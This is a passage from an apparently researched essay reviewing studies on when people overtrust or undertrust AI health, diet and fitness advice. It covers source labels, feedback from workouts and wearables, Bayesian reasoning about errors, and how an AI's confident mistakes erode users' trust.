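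The other review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight aversion to AI. On average, responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable than responses to humans (Cohen's d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person rating the human option would give a higher score than a random person rating the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The review also argues that the aversion is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

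Fitness advice doesn't fit neatly into the first review's scheme. How much carbohydrate to take in a marathon may seem like a factual question that a computer can answer, while a sore shin feels personal. But a runner may think an app that has recorded a year of her runs knows her better than a trainer she has just met.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found a clear preference for advice attributed to a human nurse over advice attributed to AI. The experiment showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. One group read that the answers came from a licensed nurse, another that they came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and a third that they came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had drafted all the conversations, including those attributed to the licensed nurse, and the researchers had then edited them.

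Participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The two AI ratings were too close to distinguish, so describing a chatbot as a medical specialist gave it no overall advantage. The gap between the nurse and the AIs was smaller when participants rated whether the person should take the advice: 3.36 out of 4 for the nurse, 3.22 for ChatGPT and 3.20 for the AI nurse.

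Some of this preference for human advice is reasonable. A nurse can lose her licence, so it makes sense for readers to give her name some weight when they can't check the advice. The preference becomes undertrust when it leads people to reject correct AI advice.

Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common sense. For lowering cholesterol, the intuitive advice was to cut saturated fat, and the counterintuitive advice was to eat fewer carbohydrates but allowed full-fat dairy. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers considered both versions accurate.

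Counterintuitive advice was rated 0.20 points less credible in the cholesterol case and 0.48 points less credible in the chest pain case. The second drop was larger than the penalty for advice coming from an AI, and it applied to the nurse's advice as well. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people rely more on gut feeling when the stakes are high. A simpler possibility is that the counterintuitive advice about chest pain was riskier to follow if wrong, so readers who doubted it may have been careful rather than closed-minded.

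The AI penalty didn't clearly change with the risk. People marked the AI down by a similar amount for advice on eggs and for advice on a possible heart attack.

The preference also depends on what people think of doctors. Participants who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was only 0.18. There was no such relationship for ChatGPT. Someone who distrusts doctors may therefore welcome a specialised health app that other people would be suspicious of.

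### Adding a dermatologist

Human supervision can recover some of the lost trust. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) asked 879 Dutch adults to imagine using an app to check a mole. Each person saw one high-risk and one low-risk result from an AI alone, and one of each from an AI working with a dermatologist. Trust averaged 65.7 out of 100 for the AI alone and 76.9 with the dermatologist.

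Adding the dermatologist also changed what people said they would do next. Their answers, combined across the worried and the merely curious users in the experiment, show that reassurance was much harder to accept than a warning:

| Result | What the person intends | AI alone | AI with dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | No plan to see a doctor within a week | 10% | 6% |
| Low risk | To see a doctor within a week anyway | 34% | 28% |

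A third of people who received an all-clear from the AI would still have gone to the doctor promptly, and involving a dermatologist reduced that share only modestly. Similarly, a runner with a sore shin might accept an app's advice to rest much more readily than its assurance that she can run.

The trust gap may be larger here than in ordinary use. Everyone saw both versions, so the contrast was hard to miss, and the participants came from a hospital's patient panel with an average age of 62. The results were simulated, so there was no true diagnosis to show whether someone who ignored a low-risk result was undertrusting the app or being sensibly careful.

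### A label that most people missed

The experiment closest to everyday diet advice found almost no effect of telling readers that an AI wrote the text. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults one of three short texts that ChatGPT had written about diets, supplements or snacks. A nutrition scientist had checked that the texts were correct. About half the participants saw a note under the text identifying its author as ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, and the others saw no source.

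Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Intention to act on the text was almost the same, at 4.38 with the note and 4.47 without it.

Most people hadn't noticed the note. Only 159 of the 383 people who received it remembered that the text named any source, and 135 (35%) correctly recalled that the source was an AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to recall this. Those who had noticed a source didn't trust the text significantly less than those who had missed the note, but they were less willing to share it.

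König and colleagues also asked participants to summarize the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend. Of the 569 who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI. A dieter who hears a tip from a friend may therefore not know that it came from a chatbot, and so cannot discount it for that reason.

### Why people both overtrust and undertrust AI

Comparing these results side by side resolves their apparent contradiction. The last column gives the gap as a share of each rating scale's range.

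| Comparison | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse or AI nurse, same advice (Landrum and colleagues) | 3.53 | 3.13 | Nurse ahead by 10% |
| Nurse or ChatGPT, same advice (Landrum and colleagues) | 3.53 | 3.21 | Nurse ahead by 8% |
| AI with dermatologist or AI alone (Swain and colleagues) | 76.9 | 65.7 | Dermatologist version ahead by 11% |
| No source or "written by ChatGPT", same text (König and colleagues) | 5.38 | 5.21 | Unlabelled text ahead by 3% |
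| Doctor's answer or accurate AI answer, source hidden (Shekar and colleagues) | 3.85 | 4.26 | AI ahead by 10% |

The questions and participants differed too much for exact comparison, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. People rated the AI's writing higher than the human's when they didn't know the source. When researchers kept the advice the same and changed who seemed to have given it, people rated it higher if it seemed to come from a human.

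Shekar and colleagues found both reactions in one project. In a third experiment, they randomly told 100 participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. Participants trusted the AI's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The false label didn't clearly increase trust in the inaccurate answers, which suggests that participants noticed quality to some extent. Physicians showed a similar bias. Those who knew which answers came from the AI rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know found no significant difference in accuracy.

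Whether participants noticed the label explains much of the disagreement about labels. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who couldn't correctly identify the source, so their result describes only people who had noticed it. König and colleagues kept everyone, as a test of real labels should, and most participants had missed the label. They also compared advice labelled as AI with advice that named no source. People who see no source may not picture a human expert, such as a nurse or dietitian, whom they could prefer to the AI.

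People who use a coaching app almost certainly know that it is software, which should make them more like Landrum's participants. But they chose to use it, whereas researchers assigned people to the AI at random, including many who would never have consulted one. In Landrum's sample, 29% had no experience with generative AI. Regular users probably start with more trust than these averages suggest, though Gallup found that recent users of AI health information were evenly divided between trust and distrust.

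What users already believe may matter more than any label, because people more readily accept advice that agrees with them, whether it is right or wrong. A runner who is convinced that carbohydrates make people fat is likely to accept an app's wrong advice to skip them on a long run. If the app correctly tells her to take 60 g an hour, she may decide that it is no good. She would then be overtrusting its bad advice and undertrusting its good advice, without any change in her general opinion of AI. None of these experiments tested that combination directly, because Landrum and König used only accurate advice and Shekar didn't record what people believed beforehand.

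### What each mistake costs

For exertion, the two mistakes usually have very different costs. Suppose that running 12 km on an injured shin would put the runner out for six weeks, or 24 sessions, while resting a healthy shin loses one session. If p is the chance that the app is right when it tells her to run, she should follow it only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 24

which means that p must be above 24/25, or 96%. If the app tells her to rest, the same costs mean that she should follow it whenever the chance that it is right is above 1/25, or 4%.

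The harm assigned to each mistake is invented, and a mild strain would give less extreme thresholds. But a runner who thinks the app is right on 80% of such mornings would be sensible to accept its advice to rest and refuse its advice to run. Her refusal might look like undertrust if the shin later proved healthy, even if she had judged the app's accuracy perfectly. The calculation only makes sense when something hurts, because she would never train if she applied the same caution every morning.

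An occasional needless rest day does little harm, but the missed training adds up if it becomes a habit. If an overcautious readiness score leads a user to skip one of her four weekly sessions, she misses 12 of the 48 sessions in a twelve-week plan. She may not notice the effect, because she can't see how fit she would otherwise have become. She can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss good advice to rest because she feels fine, which can turn a sore shin into a long layoff.

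The harm from overtrusting AI diet advice depends heavily on who follows it. A healthy adult can follow a mediocre meal plan for a week without much harm. Growing teenagers have less room for error, and *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* reports that AI plans fell short of dietitians' plans. For people with kidney disease, mistakes about sodium, potassium or phosphorus can quickly become dangerous, and *Benchmarking ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Personalized Stage-Specific Dietary Recommendations* found that chatbots including ChatGPT-4 did poorly on these nutrients.

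As AI advice improves, undertrust becomes the more harmful mistake for some of the same people. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* tested newer models on questions about fasting with kidney disease. ChatGPT-5 recommended consulting a doctor first in 92% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88%, and the evaluators judged none of the answers clinically dangerous. A patient who dismisses that recommendation as machine-made boilerplate might start fasting without seeing a doctor.

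Disbelieving good news can also waste time and money, including other people's. Swain and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a real skin-cancer app whose users had 32% more cancerous and precancerous lesions detected, but three to four times as many insurance claims for harmless ones. Even users whom the app had rated low-risk had twice as many claims for harmless lesions. A runner who can't accept that her ache is harmless might similarly pay for physiotherapy or rest for a fortnight when she needs neither.

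## How the results of a workout, diet or rest day change trust

After a few weeks with a coaching app, a runner can judge its advice by her results, such as a faster 5 km, a sore shin or an unchanged weight, instead of by how it reads. Quiz experiments show that people can correct their trust within a few rounds if they are told whether each answer was right. The results of a workout, diet or rest day are rarely that clear, and some of them come from the same device that gave the advice.

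### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people notice how good an adviser is. None of the tasks involved health. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those five again.

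In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology undergraduates and the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the group, it defended the right answer on all of the first four questions, on none of them or, in the first two experiments, on half. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student, so the share who switched to its answer shows how much its record had affected them.

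In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the chatbot persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right all four times before, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The researchers had picked a question each student was unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students for whom the chatbot had always been wrong rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so most of them relied on it without trusting it much.

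Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The chatbot persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the three groups, so its record made no difference.

Experiment 3 put both conditions in one study, with 420 students. The fifth question was now one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint giving the chatbot's answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer:

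| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Every switch in this table was a mistake, since the student gave up a correct answer. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot seems to have persuaded more students than the always-right one (48% to 38%), but that gap could be due to chance. With feedback, the students clearly told the two apart. Feedback protected them from the always-wrong chatbot, but it also seems to have left them more exposed to the other chatbot's first error. It was reasonable to trust a chatbot with a perfect record, but 67% of the students who got feedback switched to its wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who got none.

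Experiment 4 compared how American adults recruited online responded to GPT-5 and to human advisers. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions. On the last question, GPT-5's advice persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advice persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, a difference that could be due to chance. Over all five questions, people's final answers matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

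Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than growing as they see successes. This is mostly right but slightly too strong, because a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90% when they compared only questions on which it was equally likely to be right or wrong.

The students who got no feedback could sometimes recognize bad advice. During the first four questions of Experiment 3, 81% of those who disagreed with the chatbot changed their minds when it was right, compared with 48% when it was wrong. But the students who had resisted its false claims were no more suspicious of it on the fifth question. A dieter might similarly reject one bad suggestion from an app and still trust the rest.

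Some earlier studies found that people could judge an adviser without feedback. In one, published by Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000 and discussed by Jones and colleagues, participants guessed the dates of historical events. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but advice on a two-choice question, such as whether to run or rest, offers no such clue. Research by Lu and Yin, cited by Ahn and colleagues, found that when people have few results to go on, they tend to judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

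Participants had these one- or two-minute conversations in a single sitting and earned nothing for correct answers. The chatbots were also designed to argue for wrong answers. A runner with a sore shin has more reason to be careful than a student answering questions about billiard balls, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to fitness advice.

### Ignoring a result and overreacting to it

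People often don't change their opinion of an AI after learning whether it was right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 rounds, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating stayed exactly the same 67.3% of the time.

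This looks stubborn, but a single result often justifies only a small change. Biswas and colleagues compared the ratings with a standard formula for learning from successes and failures:

new estimate = (S × p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here p is the person's first estimate and S is the number of past results that the estimate counts as. Suppose a runner thinks her app is right 80% of the time and is as sure of this as if she had already seen ten results. One more success should raise her estimate to (8 + 1)/11, or 82%, while one failure should lower it to 8/11, or 73%.

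Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider by two points, and Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged rating may hide a small change of mind. People were more likely to change their ratings when the result was more surprising. On average, ratings moved about half as far as the formula implied. Those that changed moved about 95% as far, but this figure overstates how much people responded to the evidence because it excludes every time they ignored it.

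Ahn and colleagues found the opposite problem in their speed-dating experiments, first circulated in 2021, before ChatGPT. When participants learned how each date had turned out, they more often went past the AI's advice (21% of the time, up from 8%) and more often moved away from it (7%, up from 3%). Ahn and colleagues describe this as an increase in both overtrust and undertrust, as they define those terms.

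The data suggest that going a little past the AI's advice wasn't really a mistake. Accuracy improved until people moved their predictions about twice as far as the AI suggested, then began to fall. Moving away from the advice hurt accuracy. When following the AI's advice had just made a prediction worse, people were especially likely to give the AI less weight, and they then made larger errors on their next couple of predictions.

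That reaction was probably too strong, because dating is partly luck. If an AI gives each of ten couples a 70% chance of wanting a second date, about three of them will probably not want one, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. Someone who stops listening to the AI after seeing one of those three mistakes bad luck for bad advice. Workout results also depend partly on luck, so a runner can make the same mistake. How sure the app sounded may affect how harshly she judges it.

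### Why exercise, diet and rest are harder to learn from

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often hard to interpret, late or missing. Exercise, diet and rest provide examples of all three problems.

A runner feels the effects of exercise quickly, but she can't easily tell what they mean. Even a well-chosen hard session leaves muscles sore, and the soreness often gets worse the next day. In *Impact of Powdered Tart Cherry Supplementation on Performance Recovery*, participants rated their soreness and readiness to train immediately after repeated sprints and again 24 and 48 hours later. A runner who trains four times a week may have done her next session by then, so she can't be sure which one made her legs hurt. Bad sleep or worn-out shoes could also be to blame.

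Diet takes much longer to show results. In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) followed people who wore an Apple Watch for five weeks. Those who saw their true step counts reported eating less high-fat food and more produce than before, but their average weight didn't change. They may have exaggerated how much better they were eating, but a real improvement could easily have been too small to show on the scales.

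The man whose app showed a deficit was really eating 100 kcal a day more than he burned, which adds up to 3,000 kcal in 30 days. At roughly 7,700 kcal per kilogram of body fat, he would gain about 0.4 kg, less than many people's weight changes from one morning to the next. Other dietary mistakes don't affect weight at all. The man who replaced his salt with bromide kept it up for three months before he ended up in hospital.

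A needless rest day produces no visible result. If an app tells a runner to rest a healthy shin, the shin feels fine the next day. An injured shin that healed with rest would also feel fine, so she may well credit the app in both cases.

Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026), in *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, interviewed 17 regular exercisers who used a Whoop band or an Oura ring. After sleeping badly, one of them skipped training, did yoga, went for a walk, meditated and went to bed early. A great readiness score the next morning felt like proof that this had worked. The routine may have helped, but the early night alone might have produced the same score, and nobody knows what the score would have been after a normal workout.

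Some evidence suggests that warnings about poor recovery contain useful information. *Monitoring Sleep and Nightly Recovery with Wrist-Worn Wearables* reports that during a period of deliberately heavy training, people whose watches showed poorer overnight recovery improved less, and it suggests cutting back when this pattern appears. But this correlation doesn't show that those people would have improved more if they had rested. One bad morning is also a weak reason to skip a session, since the study notes that experts generally recommend averaging heart rate variability, a common ingredient of readiness scores, over several days.

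A runner can test the app's advice about her shin only by running, so what she learns depends on what she does as well as on what the app recommends. She will probably find out if she follows wrong advice to run, but if she rejects correct advice to run, she never learns that she could have run, and her undertrust can continue indefinitely. Ignoring advice to rest also tests it, but a runner who always obeys an overcautious app never discovers that she was fit to train, and she may go on overtrusting it for months.

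When something hurts, the harm an injury could do can make it sensible for a runner to accept almost any advice to rest and refuse most advice to run. But a runner who follows that rule learns almost nothing about whether the app's advice was right.

### How much one painful run shows

Even when she does run, the result may tell her less than she thinks. Suppose an app prescribes the wrong session 20% of the time, and that pain follows 30% of the wrong sessions and 10% of the right ones. These rates are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Over 1,000 sessions they would produce:

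| | Pain | No pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong session | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Right session | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

After a painful session, the chance that the app was wrong rises from 20% to 60/140, or 43%. The runner has good reason to be more suspicious, but if she blamed the app every time a session hurt, she would be mistaken 57% of the time.

She learns much less from a painless session. The chance that it was wrong falls only from 20% to 140/860, or 16%. Seven in ten wrong sessions cause no pain, and she would probably remember them as good advice. If she counted every painless session as a success, she would think the app was right 86% of the time instead of 80%. She could therefore trust the app too little after a painful run and slightly too much overall.

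She would also struggle to notice a much worse app. If an app were wrong 40% of the time, pain would follow

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

of its sessions, compared with 14% for the better app. In a twelve-week plan with 48 sessions, that is about nine painful sessions instead of seven, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could learn more from four questions, because the good adviser got all four right and the bad one got none.

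The example also assumes that a wrong session is too hard. Sessions that are too easy rarely hurt, so she could hardly use pain to recognize an app that is too cautious.

### When the watch supplies the result

If an app recommends a rest day and then scores the runner's recovery, its score isn't an independent check on its advice, even if her watch shows her a clear number every morning. Seeing the number can also change how she feels.

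Even experts can find a bad score hard to dismiss. In RAND's *When My Sleep Tracker Glitched* (2025), a researcher who has studied sleep for 20 years describes waking up to a score of 35% from a tracker in her mattress, compared with her usual 90% to 95%. She wondered whether she was getting sick.

Zahrt and colleagues tested the effect of false step counts on adults on the US West Coast who mainly got their exercise by walking and had little experience of activity trackers. Their watches showed no step count for the first week. For the next four weeks, one group saw their true count, one saw a count 40% too low and one saw a count 40% too high. A fourth group saw true counts and also learned how beliefs about exercise can affect health. Only 11 people strongly suspected that the numbers were false. The researchers removed them, along with those who dropped out or broke the rules, which left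 a final sample of 162.

People who saw the low counts came to see their activity as less adequate. Compared with those who saw true counts, they reported a worse diet, lower self-esteem and poorer mental health. Their resting heart rate rose by about 4 beats a minute, compared with a rise of less than 1 in the true-count group, and their blood pressure rose while the other group's fell.

However, telling people they had walked about 4,200 steps instead of 7,000 didn't make them walk more. The inflated counts also had little effect, perhaps because 7,000 and 9,800 both look respectable but fall short of the popular target of 10,000.

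The physical effects need confirming, because the study was exploratory and tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and the heart-rate and blood-pressure differences barely reached the usual threshold for significance. But the participants clearly believed their watches. They had little else to judge their activity by. Zahrt and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the correlation between people's actual and perceived activity levels was only 0.32.

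False sleep scores can have a similar effect on how people feel. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that showed randomly assigned feedback in the morning that they had slept well or badly. By evening, those given bad feedback felt less alert (d = 0.79) and more tired (d = 0.55) than those given good feedback. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first figure means that a random person from the bad-feedback group would feel less alert than a random person from the good-feedback group about 71% of the time.

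The false scores changed how tired people felt but did not clearly change their performance on a vigilance test. Massive Science describes a similar 2005 finding by Semler and Harvey that telling people with insomnia they had slept badly was enough to impair their day.

In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) studied people who described themselves as healthy sleepers. After participants had kept sleep diaries for a week, the researchers emailed them a false sleep score of either 92 or 22 out of 100. The low score didn't make them more worried at bedtime or change how well they reported sleeping over the following week.

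The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that only people with insomnia are vulnerable. Robson and colleagues asked about worry and sleep rather than daytime tiredness, and they emailed participants a single score instead of using a watch. Their "healthy" participants averaged 9.3 on a questionnaire where scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep. With 46 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a small effect, and it can't show what happens to someone who gets a bad score every morning.

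The effect on tiredness can increase trust in a wrong score by making it look right. Suppose a watch gives a runner a recovery score that is too low, and she feels tired all day partly because she saw it. She may take her tiredness as proof that the score was right. *Pyjamas, Polysomnography and Professional Athletes* warns that researchers have not necessarily validated readiness scores and that the scores vary widely between individuals, so such mistakes may be fairly common.

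Some of the people Ibrahim and colleagues interviewed used the scores to check how they felt, and some did the reverse. One said she would know without the device if she was tired, but that the score "validates how I'm already feeling". Another looked at a readiness score of 80 and asked herself whether she felt like an 80, though seeing the score first may influence her answer.

A Whoop user named Brian stopped looking at his recovery score first thing in the morning because he had become anxious about it. Waiting would also make his feelings a better test of the score, since he could notice how he felt before the score influenced him. A runner could get the same benefit by writing down how her shin feels before she opens the app.

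## Why a confident error can cost more trust than a hedged one

Two runners wake with sore shins, and each has an app that recommends a 12 km run. One app marks the recommendation "95% sure" and the other "60% sure". Both runners get hurt. The first runner now has reason to doubt her app's confidence scores as well as its training advice, because a score of 95% means that such recommendations should be wrong only one time in twenty. She may decide that the software can't estimate how reliable its advice is, or that the company exaggerated to sell subscriptions.

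The second runner knew in advance from the 60% score that about four in ten recommendations like hers would be wrong, so her injury gives her no new reason to think the score was misleading.

### How much one error should matter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a runner is 80% sure that her app's confidence scores are well calibrated. The only alternative she considers is that the app is right 60% of the time, whatever score it displays.

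If the app is calibrated, 5% of its "95% sure" recommendations are wrong. If the scores are meaningless, 40% of them are. So after one wrong recommendation marked "95% sure", the chance that the app is calibrated is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 33%

A wrong recommendation marked "60% sure" is different. Both kinds of app would get 40% of those wrong, so the error doesn't help her tell them apart, and she should remain 80% sure. Here is the same calculation for other scores:

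| Confidence shown with the wrong advice | How often a calibrated app would be wrong | Her belief afterwards that the app is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 70% | 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

The damage from an error grows fastest as the app's stated confidence approaches 100%. A company that rounded 95% up to 99% to make its app sound decisive would take a much bigger risk than one that rounded 60% up to 64%.

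In this example, the error lowers her trust only in confident advice. Before the error, she would expect "95% sure" recommendations to be right 88% of the time (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). After it, she would expect them to be right 72% of the time. She would still expect "60% sure" recommendations to be right 60% of the time, because both kinds of app are right that often when they say this.

Trust also takes longer to regain than to lose. The confident error divides the odds that the app is calibrated by eight, while each correct recommendation made with 95% confidence multiplies them by only about 1.6. She would need five correct recommendations in a row to be 80% sure again that the app is calibrated, so a user who stays wary for a while after a confident error isn't necessarily being unfair.

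These figures apply only if she knows the recommendation was wrong, and after most workouts she doesn't. In the earlier invented example, pain follows 30% of wrong sessions and 10% of right ones. Pain would therefore follow 11% of sessions marked "95% sure" if the app is calibrated and 18% if its scores are meaningless. One painful session should lower her belief that the app is calibrated from 80% to 71%. If she treats the pain as proof of an error and her belief drops to 33%, she will undertrust the app.

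A hedged error can leave a user's trust in the app's stated confidence intact and still lower her opinion of its skill, because she may have hoped that the app was more accurate than it claimed. Suppose she thought it equally likely that its "60% sure" recommendations were right 90% of the time or 60% of the time. One error would lower the chance that the 90% figure was correct from 50% to 20%, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

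### Confident witnesses and advisers

People seem to judge other people roughly this way. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments with college students for *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. In one about a car accident, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one. After they learned that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Both had made a mistake, so the mistake alone can't explain the reversal. The researchers warned that when people express too much confidence, one error will cast doubt on everything else they have said.

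MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this with two more experiments on opposing witnesses to a car accident. They concluded that witnesses' credibility depended on whether their beliefs had been justified, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it. By that standard, a runner might forgive an app that confidently recommended a 12 km run if she had never told it about last year's stress fracture.

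The witnesses in this research were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by believing the wrong one. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) offered prizes for accuracy and measured reliance as well as trust. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant made an estimate, received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, and then made a final estimate.

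Some advisers were about 95% sure that the weight fell within a particular ten-pound range, and others were about 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Five more photographs followed, with advice but no confidence scores or feedback. Participants then rated their adviser from 1 to 5 on qualities such as competence and reliability:

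| Adviser's record | About 95% sure | About 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

This is good evidence for the argument because the confident and hesitant advisers made the same number of errors. Confidence raised the scores of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones by 0.61 points. Accuracy mattered about twice as much, with accurate advisers scoring 1.31 points higher overall than inaccurate ones.

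Participants arguably penalized the confident advisers too little. An adviser whose 30% confidence is accurate will miss five times in a row about 17% of the time, while one whose 95% confidence is accurate will do so about once in three million tries. Participants therefore had overwhelming evidence that the confident adviser's scores were worthless, but they rated that adviser only moderately below the hesitant one.

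The adviser's earlier confidence, however, made no clear difference to how much participants relied on the advice, even in the first five rounds, when they could still see the scores. Participants moved 84% of the way towards the advice of someone who had been right and 54% of the way towards the advice of someone who had been wrong. A runner might similarly think less of an app that had been confidently wrong, yet follow it as much as one that had been hesitantly wrong.

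Other research found no penalty. In three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, people who acted confident gained status in their groups and kept it even after the others learned how they had performed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting findings. They had participants compare a confident and a cautious potential collaborator or adviser, then revealed how well each had performed.

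People who expressed overconfidence in words ended up with a worse reputation than cautious people. Those who showed it through their manner still ended up with a better one, unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that could prove false. The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability. A loud voice doesn't commit the speaker to being 70% or 95% sure, so nobody can show later that the speaker overclaimed.

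Most fitness advice, such as "Run 12 km", comes without a confidence score, and much of its apparent certainty comes from fluent wording and a tidy schedule. If people judge software as they judge colleagues, a wrong instruction with no score may damage trust less than a wrong answer labeled "95% sure". This is a guess, but if it is right, companies have a reason to make their apps sound confident without stating a number.

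### Betting on an AI

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested how an AI's confident errors affect users' trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises because, when the researchers tried real trivia, some participants looked up the answers to win more money.

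On ordinary questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when right and between 20% and 55% when wrong. A control group saw only ordinary questions. A second group saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers in a row with confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. A third group saw the same sequence, except that the five unusual answers were right and had confidence of only 10% to 40%.

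The confident errors caused a lasting loss of trust. People who saw them bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. In an analysis comparing bets before and after the errors, the estimated drop was 1.4 cents.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Earnings per question after the errors |
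|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect. The estimated drop was about a third of the drop after five errors, so one error may still matter a little. With more than five errors, earnings kept falling but bets did not.

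Trust recovered slowly. From question 40 on, after 25 ordinary questions, people who had seen five confident errors judged the AI's answers correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had seen none. They had relearned how to read the AI's scores, but they still bet less on its answers, 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

Participants could bet that an answer was right or that it was wrong, so a low bet means they weren't sure what to infer from the score. The bets therefore measure something narrower than trust in the AI's answers. This fits the argument about calibration quite well, since the runner in the Bayesian example also lost faith in her app's scores.

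The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from confidence, because the second group also saw more errors. The control group would have seen one or two wrong answers in the same five questions, while the second group saw five in a row. No group saw five hedged errors in a row, because hedged errors appeared only among the ordinary questions, which everyone saw.

A mismatch between confidence and accuracy can reduce trust even without extra errors. The third group's five unusual answers were all correct, so it saw fewer errors than the control group, but it still bet less. The effect was smaller than after confident errors. The third group later earned 4.2 cents a question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for the control group.

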